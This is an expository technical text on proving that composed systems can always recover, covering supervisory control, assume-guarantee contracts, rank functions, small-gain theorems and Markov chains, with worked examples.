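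The number of joint states is a poor guide to how difficult a system is to check. Pilbrow and Malik checked a model of a wafer-processing tool with $4.4 \times 10^{14}$ joint states in 0.3 seconds, without searching a final composition. A detailed model of a manufacturing system had fewer joint states, $1.8 \times 10^{13}$, but left between 8 million and 31 million states for the final check, depending on the strategy.

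Checking recoverability is NP-hard in the number of components, so no choice of order or reductions is likely to remove the exponential worst case. If nothing can be simplified, the final model is as large as the original system and the earlier steps are wasted. For *n* components, Malik and colleagues count up to 2*n* − 1 rounds of hiding and simplification and *n* − 1 compositions. This work is small compared with the savings if simplification makes the final model exponentially smaller, as it often does.

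### Fixing the interfaces in advance

Designers can also make a system easier to check by restricting how its parts interact. *Hierarchical interface-based supervisory control*, which Ryan Leduc and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, divides a system into a high level and several low-level subsystems. Each subsystem interacts only with the high level, through an interface in which requests and answers alternate. For example, the high level of a factory might send the request *repair* to a repair cell, which answers *fixed* or *scrapped*.

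The high level has to meet two conditions:

- Together with the interfaces, it is recoverable.
- It accepts every answer that an interface allows.

Each subsystem has to meet four:

- Together with its interface, it is recoverable.
- It accepts every request that its interface allows.
- After a request, it can reach each answer that its interface allows by local events alone.
- Between requests, it can reach a recovered state by local events alone.

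These conditions guarantee that the whole system is recoverable from any reachable state. An interface counts as recovered only between requests, so every busy subsystem must still be able to give some answer, and the high level has to accept it. Once no requests are open, the high level has a path to a recovered state. The subsystems can follow this path because they accept each request on it and can produce each answer. Each subsystem can then reach a recovered state by itself.

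No check has to combine the high level with the inner workings of a subsystem, or combine two subsystems. If a supplier changes the repair cell but keeps its interface, only the cell needs a new check. The largest single part now limits what a program can handle, and the program can apply the stepwise method within that part.

The conditions are stricter than recoverability. A repair cell that can never answer *scrapped* fails the check if its interface lists that answer, even if the factory could always recover without it. Subsystems also cannot share a resource directly. If two repair cells need the same crane and test rig, the designer has to move the allocation of the crane and rig to the high level. The jam from the two-resource example can still occur there, but checking the high level will detect it.

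## Assume-guarantee contracts for recovery

The hierarchical conditions are a set of assume-guarantee contracts with a fixed form. For the many other forms contracts can take, engineers need a rule for deciding when contracts proved for single components imply something about the whole system. Such rules have existed for safety since the early 1980s, but recovery needs different ones.

### Contracts in one direction

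The simplest rule, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli put into this form in the mid-1980s, has two premises above the line and a conclusion below it:

$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\, M_1\, \langle P\rangle \qquad\quad \langle \textit{true}\rangle\, M_2\, \langle A\rangle}{\langle \textit{true}\rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle P\rangle}$$

The triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system containing M has property P if it meets assumption A. So if M₁ guarantees P under A, and M₂ guarantees A without any assumption, the combined system has P. This is because every run of the combined system is also a run of M₂, so it satisfies A. It is also a run of M₁, and since it satisfies A, it satisfies P.

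Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, prove that this rule is complete for properties of runs, meaning that whenever the conclusion is true, some A can be used to prove it. But the rule saves work only if A is much simpler than M₂, and the A in their proof is a full description of one component's behaviour.

A run in which a machine never recovers is acceptable as long as the machine always could have recovered, so recoverability is not a property of individual runs. The assume-guarantee rule still works for recoverability if A is an interface with may and must moves. If M₁ combined with A passes the may/must check, and M₂ correctly implements A, then M₁ and M₂ together are recoverable.

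### Components that rely on each other

Most components depend on each other in both directions. Suppose G₁ and G₂ are conditions on single states, such as "the pressure is below the limit", and each component has a contract that mentions the other's condition:

- M₁ ensures that G₁ holds at the start, and at any later moment if G₂ has held at every earlier moment.
- M₂ ensures that G₂ holds at the start, and at any later moment if G₁ has held at every earlier moment.

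Together these contracts prove that G₁ and G₂ always hold. If either failed, there would be a first moment at which one of them did. That moment could not be the start. Both conditions would have held at every earlier moment, so by the contracts both must hold at that moment too, which is a contradiction. *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) gives a rule of this kind for processes that communicate by messages.

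The proof depends on each contract assuming only that the other component's condition held earlier. If the contracts required only that G₁ hold whenever G₂ does, and vice versa, both conditions could fail in the same step without either component breaking its contract. Abadi and Lamport therefore require a guarantee to stay true for at least one step longer than the assumption.

A sound circular rule can fail to prove a true property. In an example from Namjoshi and Trefler, two programs pass four tokens around in a circle. Each program has a left and a right hand, and all four hands are full at the start. At every step, each left hand passes its token to the same program's right hand, and each right hand passes its token to the other program's left hand. Both left hands always stay full, but the rule cannot prove this from contracts that mention only the left hands, because each left hand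 gets its next token from a right hand that no contract mentions. Adding the right hands to the contracts makes the proof possible. Namjoshi and Trefler prove that a circular rule with such extra conditions is complete for a large class of properties of runs. If the assumption about the outside world mentions only variables that the components share, the extra conditions need only shared variables too.

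### The same circle for recovery

The same kind of circular argument cannot prove recovery. The two plants that need each other to restart both satisfy their contracts even if both stay down permanently.

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, show the difference with two processes. One repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, the other copies *c* into *d*, and both variables start at 0. For the guarantees "*c* is always 0" and "*d* is always 0", the circular argument is correct. For "*c* is eventually 1" and "*d* is eventually 1", each process still meets its contract, but both variables stay at 0 forever. Abadi and Lamport call violations of "eventually" guarantees "sins of omission", because they do not happen at any particular instant.

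The induction needs a first moment of failure, and there is none here, because P might still restart later however long it has been down. Following the dependencies into the future does not help either, since P's restart waits for a later restart of Q, which waits for an even later restart of P.

A deadline turns the promise back into a safety property. Suppose P's contract guarantees that P is running at time *t* if Q was running ten minutes before, and Q's contract guarantees the same with the roles reversed. Any violation now happens at a definite time, so induction works again. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) uses this idea for computer networks, with assumptions that mention the time explicitly so that circular reasoning stays sound. The induction has to start from a plant that is already running, so the proof correctly fails if both plants are down.

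### Breaking every circle

*A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties* (Stark, 1986) gives a rule that works for eventual behaviour. For every pair of components, the engineer writes down what each guarantees to the other. Each component must meet its guarantees if the other components meet the guarantees they made to it. The rule also requires that, in every run, at least one guarantee in each cycle of guarantees holds.

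To see why this is enough, suppose that some component violates a guarantee. Then another component must have violated a guarantee that the first relies on, a third must have violated one that the second relies on, and so on. Because there are finitely many components, this chain eventually returns to an earlier component. That gives a cycle of violated guarantees, which the extra condition rules out.

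The two plants fail this condition because a run in which both stay down breaks both promises in the circle. If P can start by itself, its promise always holds, and so Q's does too.

An invariant can also break a circle of promises. One of Stark's examples is a ring of processes that share a resource only one of them may use at a time. A single token travels around the ring, and a process may use the resource only while it has the token. Each process relies on the one before it to pass the token on, so the promises form a circle. The invariant is that there is always exactly one token in the ring, so the processes can't all be waiting for it.

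### Recovering in stages

Stark's rule proves that something happens in every run, usually with the help of fairness. Recoverability needs only one path from each reachable state, so an engineer can choose which component recovers first. For two components X and Y, it is enough to prove three things:

1. **Joint invariant.** Some condition *I* holds at the start, and every move of the system preserves it.
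2. **X can recover first.** From every state that satisfies *I*, X can reach a recovered state using only its local events and shared events that Y offers in every state *I* allows.
3. **Y can recover next.** From every state that satisfies *I* and in which X has recovered, Y can reach a recovered state while X stays in recovered states.

The system is then recoverable. Every reachable state satisfies *I*, so X has a path to a recovered state. The system still satisfies *I* at the end of that path, so Y also has a path to a recovered state, and X is still recovered when Y reaches it. Following X's path and then Y's therefore leads to a joint recovered state.

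The proof for X requires only a list of the moves that Y always offers, and the proof for Y requires only the recovered part of X. Neither requires the full set of joint states, but someone still has to prove the invariant.

The order matters. The technician has to come before the repairable machine, because an absent technician does not offer *repair*. A technician who is away can always return, whatever the machine is doing, and the machine can then be repaired while the technician stays free. For the two plants, neither order works unless one plant can start by itself.

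Chains can also be longer, and a component can appear in more than one stage. In the two-resource example where both machines take r1 first, neither machine can always recover first, since the other might be holding r1. Three stages solve this, with the invariant that a machine can hold r2 only if it also holds r1.

| Stage | What happens | Why the moves are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B finishes its repair if it holds anything | B holds r1, so A holds nothing |
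| 2 | A recovers | B now holds nothing |
| 3 | B recovers if it is still failed | A is normal, holds nothing and stays where it is |

Some rules that verification researchers call circular have the same structure. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) has a "circular rule" in which the first component satisfies a property without any assumption. The second component relies on that property to guarantee another, which the first component then relies on to provide the final guarantee.

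A staged proof can also rest on an unstated assumption. In *Trust by design*, Fettke and Reisig (2026) model a company's refund department as six modules and prove that it eventually approves or rejects every claim. The proof chains together one small property per module, such as "a claim with a decider leads to an approval or a rejection". But the module that chooses a decider needs an idle member of staff who is authorised to handle the article, and staff may not decide their own claims. If the only authorised person is also the customer, the claim waits forever. The proof therefore needs an invariant that an eligible person is idle or can become idle, but the written version does not establish one.

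### Self-stabilising systems

Researchers in distributed computing have used staged recovery for decades. In 1974, Edsger Dijkstra introduced the term *self-stabilising* for a system that reaches a legitimate state from any starting state and then stays legitimate. In the early 1990s, Anish Arora and Mohamed Gouda described fault tolerance in terms of two conditions. *Closure* means the system stays within a set of states once there, and *convergence* means it eventually reaches that set.

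Shlomi Dolev and colleagues used these ideas to combine algorithms in layers. For example, the lower layer might arrange the computers in a network into a tree, while the upper layer uses the tree to decide whose turn it is. The upper layer must not change the lower layer's variables, so the lower layer stabilises whatever the upper layer does. Once the tree is correct and stays correct, the upper layer stabilises too.

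This proves more than recoverability because it guarantees recovery, even from unreachable states. But it also requires more, and the technician does not fit the scheme because a technician who has returned may leave again before the machine is repaired. The staged rule for recoverability needs only a path on which the technician stays. Gouda later studied *weak* stabilisation, which likewise requires only that a path to a legitimate state exists.

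### Adding up local ranks

A rank function with non-negative integer values proves recoverability. In every state that is not recovered, some available move lowers the rank. The rank cannot keep falling forever, so a path of such moves must end in a recovered state. Rank functions are discrete analogues of the Lyapunov functions that engineers use for continuous systems.

Every recoverable system has a rank function, the length of the shortest path to a recovered state. Finding it usually requires searching the joint states, which engineers want to avoid. Giving each component its own rank and adding the ranks together takes less computation.

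In the two-resource example, the local ranks are the distances for each machine alone: 0 for normal, 3 for failed, 2 for holding one resource and 1 for holding both. These are the sums in the original version, where the machines take the resources in opposite orders:

| | B0 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A0** | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **A1** | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **A2** | 2 | 5 | 4, no move | impossible |
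| **A3** | 1 | 4 | impossible | impossible |

In every state except (A0, B0) and (A2, B2), at least one machine can take the next step of its repair, which lowers the sum by one. The proof fails only at (A2, B2), the jam. If both machines take r1 first, (A2, B2) cannot occur, and the same sum proves that the system is recoverable.

The difficult part is finding suitable ranks. Once they are fixed, we only need to show that each reachable unrecovered state has an available move that lowers their sum. That is a safety property, so all the methods for proving safety apply, including circular contracts.

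### When no local ranks exist

The timeout repair, in which a machine that holds one resource may give it up, is also recoverable, but the same sum does not work as its rank. Giving up a resource in (A2, B2) leads to (A1, B2) or (A2, B1), which raises the sum from 4 to 5. Changing the rank of (A2, B2) to 7 fixes this, because both moves out of it then lower the rank. From (A1, B2) or (A2, B1), the machine that already holds a resource can still lower the rank by taking the second one.

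But 7 is a rank for the pair, and no choice of local ranks produces a sum that works. Suppose one did, with *a*(*i*) as the rank of A in state *i* and *b*(*j*) as the rank of B in state *j*. The only moves from (A2, B2) are for A or B to give up, so at least one of these must lower the sum. Say it is A, so *a*(1) is less than *a*(2). When A is in A1, its only possible move is to A2, which raises the sum. B therefore has to provide the lowering move in all four states where A is in A1:

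- In (A1, B0), B can only fail, so *b*(0) > *b*(1).
- In (A1, B1), B can only take r2, so *b*(1) > *b*(2).
- In (A1, B2), B can give up or take r1. Giving up would raise the sum, so *b*(2) > *b*(3).
- In (A1, B3), B can only finish, so *b*(3) > *b*(0).

Together these require *b*(0) to be greater than itself. If B's giving up lowers the sum instead, the same argument applies with the machines swapped. Giving r1 and r2 their own ranks does not help, because what a resource adds to the sum depends only on which machine holds it, and that machine's rank could include the same amount.

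So the system may still be recoverable even if a program searches for local ranks and finds none. For example, a staged proof works here. First, A releases whatever it holds, by giving up or finishing its repair. B can then recover, and A recovers after that while B stays normal.

Whether local ranks exist also depends on how the designer divides the system. Suppose a single allocator manages both resources and records who holds each one. Its rank can be 3 when A holds r1 and B holds r2, and 0 otherwise. Adding this to the machines' original ranks gives 7 for (A2, B2) and leaves the rank of every other state unchanged, so a sum of local ranks now works. Separate ranks for the two resources could not add this 3, because neither resource's state shows that different machines hold the two resources.

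Local invariants have a similar limitation. Cohen, Namjoshi and Saar (2010) explain that even the strongest invariant made of separate conditions for each process can be too weak to prove a true safety property. One remedy they describe is to add shared variables that record facts about a process's internal state. In both cases, the proof needs information that the original interfaces did not expose.

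### Learning an assumption

Engineers often write assumptions by hand, which requires them to understand both sides of an interface. An assumption must be strong enough to prove the property but weak enough for the component it describes to satisfy.

Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, automate the search for safety properties. Their method uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin developed for learning an unknown state machine by asking questions about it. The unknown machine here is the *weakest assumption*, which allows every sequence of shared events that cannot make M₁ violate the property. L* asks whether particular sequences are allowed, and a model checker answers by simulating them on M₁. When L* has enough answers, it proposes an assumption, and the program tests it with the one-way rule:

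1. It checks whether M₁ has the property under the proposed assumption. If not, the assumption is too weak, and the counterexample shows which behaviour to exclude.
2. Otherwise, it checks whether M₂ meets the assumption. If so, the system has the property.
3. If M₂ does not meet it, the program tries M₂'s counterexample on M₁. Either this violates the property, which means that the system really is faulty, or the assumption was too strong and L* has to allow the sequence.

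One of their examples is a communication channel with two components. *Input* accepts an item, sends it on, and waits for an acknowledgement. *Output* receives the item, outputs it, and acknowledges it. The property to check is that inputs and outputs alternate, beginning with an input. An L* query on "send, output" returns yes, but a query on "send, acknowledge" returns no, because *Input* could then accept a second item before the first has been output. *Input* needs exactly one output between each send and its acknowledgement, and *Output* provides this.

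The process always ends. If the smallest state machine for the weakest assumption has *n* states, L* makes at most *n* − 1 wrong proposals, and it often stops earlier because a simpler assumption is enough for the given M₂. Cobleigh and colleagues applied the method to control software for K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA. An earlier paper, *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* by Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, also addressed how to describe the environments in which a component works correctly.

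The method does not carry over directly to recoverability. The assumptions it learns only limit which sequences of events may occur, and neither prohibitions nor traces are enough to establish recoverability. An algorithm for learning recovery assumptions would also have to learn what the environment keeps available.

### Dividing the property by a component

*Partial model checking*, which Henrik Reif Andersen introduced in 1995, derives an assumption directly from the property. Given a property φ and a component M, it computes a new property φ/M, called the quotient, such that for every possible environment T,

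$$M \parallel T \text{ has } \varphi \iff T \text{ has } \varphi/M.$$

The quotient is therefore the weakest assumption M needs about the rest of the system. Unlike L*, the method covers recoverability, because its logic can express both "always" and "some path leads to".

The machine that can fail, retry and be repaired is a good example. *Fail* and *retry* are local, so they place no requirement on the technician. The machine can fail at any time, so a repair has to be possible later from every state the technician may reach. The technician must also be able to become free afterwards, since the pair has recovered only when both components have. The quotient is

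$$\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\,\langle\textit{repair}\rangle\,\mathbf{EF}\ \textit{free},$$

where ⟨*repair*⟩ means that *repair* is possible and leads to a state where the rest of the formula is true. A technician who can always return meets this requirement, and one who might resign does not. If the machine can also be destroyed by a local event, the quotient is simply *false*, because no technician can help.

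With more than two components, the program divides the property by one component after another until only *true* or *false* is left. The formula can grow instead of the model. Each division can multiply the formula's size by roughly the number of states in the component, so the program has to simplify it after each step. Dividing the property this way is closely related to the stepwise method of simplifying and combining components. Two components are conflict equivalent exactly when dividing recoverability by each of them gives two properties that the same environments satisfy.

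### Invariants found one component at a time

For safety, recent work has also automated part of the proof for each component. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) look for *inductive invariants*, conditions that hold at the start, that every move preserves, and that imply the safety property. Such conditions can prove a protocol correct for any number of participants, whereas a search through states can only check one number at a time. But they tend to be long, because every move of the whole system has to preserve them.

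Dardik and Kang instead look for a *local* inductive invariant for each component, one that only that component's own moves have to preserve. The components form a chain, and each may assume a condition on shared events that the previous component guarantees. Together, the local invariants form an inductive invariant for the whole system.

They first tested this on two-phase commit, a protocol that lets several databases agree whether to carry out a transaction. In the first phase, each database reports that it is prepared. In the second, a manager tells them all to commit if every one is prepared, and otherwise to abort. The safety property is that no database commits while another aborts. The databases' contract assumes, among other things, that nobody receives a commit message until every database has reported that it is prepared.

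The existing tool Endive found an invariant for the whole protocol in 34.8 seconds. For the separate components, it took 15.4 seconds for the databases, 30.4 for the network and 6.1 for the manager. The three searches take 52 seconds in sequence. Running them in parallel is slightly faster than searching for a global invariant, but saves little time because most of the difficulty is in the network.

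The benefit was larger for a protocol that MongoDB, a database company, uses to keep copies of data consistent. Endive failed on the whole protocol, and Dardik and Kang had to write the global invariant by hand.

| Part of the protocol | Endive's search | Steps in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Whole protocol | failed | 1,686 |
| Committed entries | 19.8 s | 61 |
| Servers' logs | failed | 123 |
| Leaders and terms of office | failed | 188 |

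Endive found a local invariant for only the smallest of the three components, so Dardik and Kang wrote the other two by hand. They also chose how to divide both protocols and wrote all the conditions between components themselves. But the three local proofs together have 372 steps, less than a quarter of the number in the global proof. The contracts run in only one direction, and Dardik and Kang leave circular contracts to future work.

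This covers only the safety half of a recovery proof. If the network loses every message, a two-phase commit never finishes a transaction but still satisfies the safety property. Local invariants can supply the joint invariant that a staged proof starts from. Given suitable ranks, they could in principle also prove that a rank-lowering move is always available, but an engineer would still have to find those ranks.

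## Continuous and random components

Loads, temperatures and voltages change continuously, and here too, components that each recover can form a system that does not. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts by which two servers' loads exceed their normal levels, with negative values for loads below normal. Each excess shrinks by itself, but each server also passes work to the other, with a strength *k*:

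$$x_1' = -x_1 + k\,x_2, \qquad x_2' = -x_2 + k\,x_1.$$

The prime stands for the rate of change. If one server stays at its normal level, the other returns to normal whatever *k* is. To see what the pair does, add the two equations and then subtract them:

$$(x_1+x_2)' = (-1+k)(x_1+x_2), \qquad (x_1-x_2)' = (-1-k)(x_1-x_2).$$

The factors −1 + *k* and −1 − *k* are the eigenvalues of the system. For *k* = 0.5 they are −0.5 and −1.5, so the sum and the difference both decay to zero, and the pair recovers from every starting point. For *k* = 2 they are 1 and −3, so the difference still decays to zero, but the sum grows without limit unless it starts at exactly zero.

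Even for *k* = 0.5, the loads approach normal but never reach it. The recovered states of a continuous system should therefore form a region, such as all states in which both loads are within 0.1 of normal.

### Input-to-state stability and small gains

With *k* = 2, each server amplifies the disturbances that it receives from the other. *Input-to-state stability*, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, measures this amplification. A component with state *x* and input *u* has the property if

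$$|x(t)| \le \beta(|x(0)|,\,t) + \gamma(\sup|u|).$$

The first term limits the effect of the starting point and dies away over time. The second limits the lasting effect of the input. The function γ is the component's *gain*. It is zero when the input is zero and increases with the size of the input. For the first server, the input is $x_2$, and solving its equation gives

$$|x_1(t)| \le e^{-t}\,|x_1(0)| + |k|\,\sup|x_2|,$$

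so its gain is |*k*|.

The *small-gain condition* for two components requires a disturbance to shrink after passing through both gains. Here a disturbance of size *d* in one server causes a disturbance of at most |*k*|*d* in the other, which returns to the first as at most *k*²*d*, so the condition is *k*² < 1. It holds for *k* = 0.5 and fails for *k* = 2.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because gains measure the size of an effect but not its direction. If the second server responded in the opposite direction, with $x_2' = -x_2 - k\,x_1$, the eigenvalues would be −1 ± *ik*. The pair would then spiral back to normal for every *k*, but the gains would be unchanged, so the check would still fail for *k* = 2.

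Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, extend the condition to any number of components. If all the gains are constant factors, they form a matrix, and the condition is that the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Checking the components in pairs is not enough. Suppose that every server in a group affects every other with a gain of 0.3. Each pair passes, since 0.3² is 0.09. But the spectral radius for *n* servers is 0.3(*n* − 1), which is 0.9 for four servers and 1.2 for five, and a group of five does diverge. Recovery also slows as the group approaches that size. The sum of the excess loads decays at a rate of 0.7 for two servers but only 0.1 for four. *The Small-Gain Condition for Infinite Networks Modeled on ℓ^∞-Spaces* (2025) makes the same point about growing networks in general.

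If the condition holds, the components' stability proofs combine into one for the whole system. Such a proof usually relies on a *Lyapunov function*, which is never negative and decreases along every trajectory, much as a rank falls along a path to recovery. Ardelean, Casadei and Frasca (2026), in *Scalable Practical Synchronization of Heterogeneous Linear Systems*, divide each component's function by a suitable weight and take the largest result. For the two servers, the larger of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$ works, because the larger deviation from normal load shrinks at a rate of at least 1 − |*k*| times its size. *Input-to-state stability of interconnected hybrid systems* (2010) constructs a similar function for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps.

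Ardelean and colleagues also warn that a controller designed in continuous time may fail on a computer that updates it only at intervals. For example, the control *u* = −3*x*, applied continuously, brings the system *x′* = *u* back to zero. But if the computer measures *x* once per time unit and holds *u* constant in between, *x* changes to *x* − 3*x* = −2*x* by the next update, so its distance from zero doubles each time. A model that leaves out the sampling would wrongly predict that the system recovers.

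It is also not enough for each component to settle when its input is zero, even if the components form a chain with no feedback. Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, gives this example:

$$x_1' = -x_1 + x_2\,x_1^2, \qquad x_2' = -x_2.$$

The second component does not depend on the first and always settles. The first settles if $x_2$ is zero. But if both start at 2, $x_1$ becomes infinite after about 0.35 time units, when $x_2$ has fallen only to 1.4. The first component is not input-to-state stable, because any constant positive input, however small, drives it to infinity if it starts at a large enough value. Chains of input-to-state stable components do not have this problem, even without a small-gain condition.

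### When a controller can bring the system back

Input-to-state stability is a stronger property than recoverability. It requires every trajectory to return once the inputs stop, whereas recoverability requires only that some path leads back. The two coincide for a system without choices or disturbances, because each state has only one future, but they differ when a controller can act.

Suppose an operator can add or remove work at the first server, so that for *k* = 2

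$$x_1' = -x_1 + 2x_2 + u.$$

With no limit on *u*, the operator can set *u* = −2*x*₂, which cancels the effect of the second server on the first. The first load then returns to normal, and then the second does too. So the system is recoverable, even though it is unstable without the operator.

Now suppose *u* must stay between −1 and 1. The sum of the excess loads, *s*, satisfies *s′* = *s* + *u*. Once *s* reaches 1, the operator can at best hold it there, and above 1 it grows whatever the operator does. Every reachable state with *s* ≥ 1 or *s* ≤ −1 is therefore blocking. From any other state, the operator can bring the sum to zero and then wait for the difference to decay.

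A small-gain check of the two servers alone rejects this system because it leaves out the operator. Engineers can instead choose a control rule and check the system with that rule included. For instance, *u* = −2*x*₂ makes the first server's gain zero. But the result then applies only to the chosen rule, and another rule may work where that one fails.

### Certified components and certified wiring

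Small-gain theorems combine one kind of contract. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) develop a common framework for contracts between discrete components and contracts between continuous ones.

The discrete version has five steps:

1. **Describe each component as a Moore machine.** It has a *view* *v*, which computes its output from its state, and an *update* *u*, which computes its next state from its state and its input.
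2. **Give each component a contract.** This consists of a condition φ on its states, an assumption α about its inputs and a guarantee γ about its outputs. The component is *certified* if

$$\varphi(s)\land\alpha(a)\Rightarrow\varphi(u(s,a)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varphi(s)\Rightarrow\gamma(v(s)).$$

3. **Describe the wiring by two maps.** One computes the whole system's output from the components' outputs. The other computes the components' inputs from their outputs and the input from outside. Such a pair of maps, which carry information in opposite directions, is a *lens*. A Moore machine is itself a lens, so connecting components amounts to composing lenses.
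4. **Certify the wiring.** The components' guarantees have to imply the guarantee of the whole. Together with the assumption about the outside input, they also have to imply every component's assumption.
5. **Combine the certificates.** If the wiring and all the components are certified, so is the whole system.

For example, suppose the two servers update their loads in steps, with each new load equal to half the server's old load plus *k*/2 times the other's. Let each server guarantee that its load stays between −1 and 1, and assume the same about the other. The new load is at most 0.5 + 0.5*k* in absolute value, so both servers are certified if *k* is between 0 and 1. The wiring connects each server's output to the other's input, so each server's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption. Both loads therefore stay in range if they start there. The assumptions are circular, but a Moore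 machine's input can affect only its later outputs, which provides the one-step delay that circular safety contracts need.

This proves safety but not recovery, because with *k* = 1 the servers still meet their contracts, but if both loads start at 1, they stay there forever.

For recovery, Capucci and Myers replace the true-or-false conditions with numbers, and "implies" with "is at least". The function φ(*x*) now measures how far the component is from its equilibrium, and α(*a*) measures the size of its input. A continuous component is certified if

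$$\varphi' + \varphi(x) \;\le\; \alpha(a) + \lambda(\varphi(x)),$$

where φ′ is the rate at which φ changes over time and λ is the *slack*. The slack has to be small enough for *s* − λ(*s*) to keep increasing without limit as *s* increases. The component is then locally input-to-state stable, meaning that the bound holds near the equilibrium and for small enough inputs.

Wiring can also use up slack, because the components' inputs may be larger than the outside input alone would allow. When certified parts are composed, their slacks add up, and the total must still be small enough.

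For the two servers in continuous time, φ can be the square of the load. The first server's φ changes at the rate $-2x_1^2 + 2k\,x_1x_2$, which is at most $-x_1^2 + k^2x_2^2$. With α(*a*) = *k*²*a*², this server therefore meets its contract without slack, and so does the second. When the servers are connected, their α terms add up to $k^2(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, which is *k*² times the total φ. There is no outside input to account for any of this, so the wiring needs a slack of *k*²*s*, which is small enough only if *k*² < 1. For *k* = 0.5, this proves that the total φ decreases at a rate of at least 0.75 times its size. For *k* = 2, the contracts do not prove stability.

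Capucci and Myers prove that certificates compose in both versions. They do not show how to find a suitable φ, α or γ for a given component, and they leave practical implementations to future work. They also hope to cover properties of whole runs, such as returning to a recovered state infinitely often.

### Computing contracts from resilience

*Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) computes assumptions and guarantees automatically for a narrower class of systems. Time advances in steps, and each component's next state is a function of its current state plus a weighted sum of its neighbours' states. Each component must meet a requirement over a fixed number of steps, such as staying in a safe region throughout or ending in a target region.

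They treat the neighbours' influence as a disturbance. A component's *resilience* is the largest disturbance per step that it can tolerate, whatever the direction, and still meet its requirement. If it fails even without a disturbance, its resilience is zero. For two components, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the first component's resilience.
2. Require the second to stay within a range where its influence on the first does not exceed this resilience.
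3. Compute the second component's resilience under the stricter requirement, and restrict the first in the same way.
4. Repeat until neither requirement changes.

Suppose each component's next state is half its current state plus *c* times the other's, and both must stay between −10 and 10 from any start in that range. Each can tolerate a disturbance of 5, because half of 10 plus 5 is 10. If *c* = 0.1, the other component adds at most 1, so the algorithm stops immediately. If *c* = 1, the second component has to stay within 5 of zero. It can then tolerate a disturbance of only 2.5, so the first has to stay within 2.5 of zero, and the ranges keep halving forever. No positive range would work, because the sum of the two states grows by half at every step.

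Monir and colleagues prove that the contracts are correct if the algorithm stops. For two components, the resulting assumptions are also the largest of the kind that allows any disturbance up to a fixed size. With three or more, the designer must divide each component's tolerance among its neighbours, and a poor division can make the assumptions stricter than necessary.

| System | Requirement | Strongest coupling | Result |
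|---|---|---|---|
| Three linear components | stay in the safe region for 3 steps | 0.009 | contracts after 3 rounds; all 100 simulated runs succeeded |
| Two linear components | be in the target region at step 3 | 0.001 | contracts after 3 rounds; all 10 runs succeeded |
| The same two | reach the target region within 4 steps | 0.001 | contracts after 3 rounds; all 15 runs succeeded |

The third result is less certain than the others because it uses a resilience value estimated from 13 samples, with 95% confidence. The coupling in all three examples is so weak that they provide little evidence of how well the method would work when components strongly affect one another.

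A more realistic example is a small direct-current electricity grid with two sources and three loads. At step 15, every voltage must be within 45 volts of the nominal 450. The computed tolerances range from 24.73 for one load to 75.66 for another, so they also show which unit needs the most protection from its neighbours. All four simulated runs met the requirement.

Reaching a target by a deadline is a stronger requirement than being able to reach it at some point. But these contracts cover only a fixed number of steps from a given set of starting states. To prove recoverability, an engineer would also have to show that the system is always in one of those states.

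### Recovery in Markov chains

A *Markov chain* is a transition system in which every transition has a fixed probability. A finite chain is recoverable if and only if it returns to a recovered state with probability 1 from every reachable state.

To see why, suppose the chain is recoverable and has *n* states. From each reachable state, a path of fewer than *n* transitions leads to a recovered state. Let *p* be the probability of the least likely of these paths. In every *n* steps, the chain has a chance of at least *p* of recovering, so the probability that it has not recovered after *mn* steps is at most $(1-p)^m$, which tends to zero as *m* grows. Conversely, if the chain can reach a blocking state, it does so with some positive probability and then never recovers.

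The answer therefore depends only on which transitions have a non-zero probability. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) uses the same fact for systems whose probabilities depend on unknown parameters. If two sets of parameter values leave the same transitions possible, the system keeps returning with probability 1 under both or under neither.

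This equivalence fails for infinite chains. Suppose a queue with no maximum length grows by one with probability 0.6 at each step and shrinks by one with probability 0.4. It can become empty from any length, but starting from a length of one, the probability that it ever does is only 2/3.

Even in a finite chain, a single very unlikely transition can change the answer. Suppose a machine enters a trap with probability 0.0001 per step. A record of 1,000 steps has about a 90% chance of not containing this event, and it takes about 30,000 steps to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Yet the probability that the machine enters the trap within 10,000 steps is

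$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

Recovery can also be certain but slow. If a repair succeeds with probability 0.0001 per step and nothing else can happen, recovery takes 10,000 steps on average.

### Recovery probabilities under coupling

A specification may therefore require recovery by a certain time with a certain probability. Suppose two components are each in a recovered state at that time with a probability of at least 0.99. The probability that at least one is not is at most 0.01 + 0.01, so both have recovered with a probability of at least 0.98. This bound holds however strongly the components depend on each other. If they were independent, it would be only slightly higher, at 0.9801. With 100 such components, the general bound falls to zero, while the bound under independence is still about 0.37.

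Both probabilities have to refer to the same moment, since two pumps that take turns being idle are never idle together. They also have to hold inside the composition. In the original two-resource example, each machine by itself recovers with probability 1. Suppose both have failed, and each event is equally likely to come from either machine. The first machine to act takes one resource. If it also acts next, it gets the second resource, but if the other machine acts next, that machine takes the second resource and the system jams. A double failure therefore leads directly to the jam with probability 0.5. Since the system can reach the jam from every state, it will eventually jam with probability 1.

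Contracts can supply probabilities that do hold in the composition. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver:

- The sender has a collision with a probability below 0.1.
- If that is so, the channel broadcasts the message with a probability of at least 0.8.
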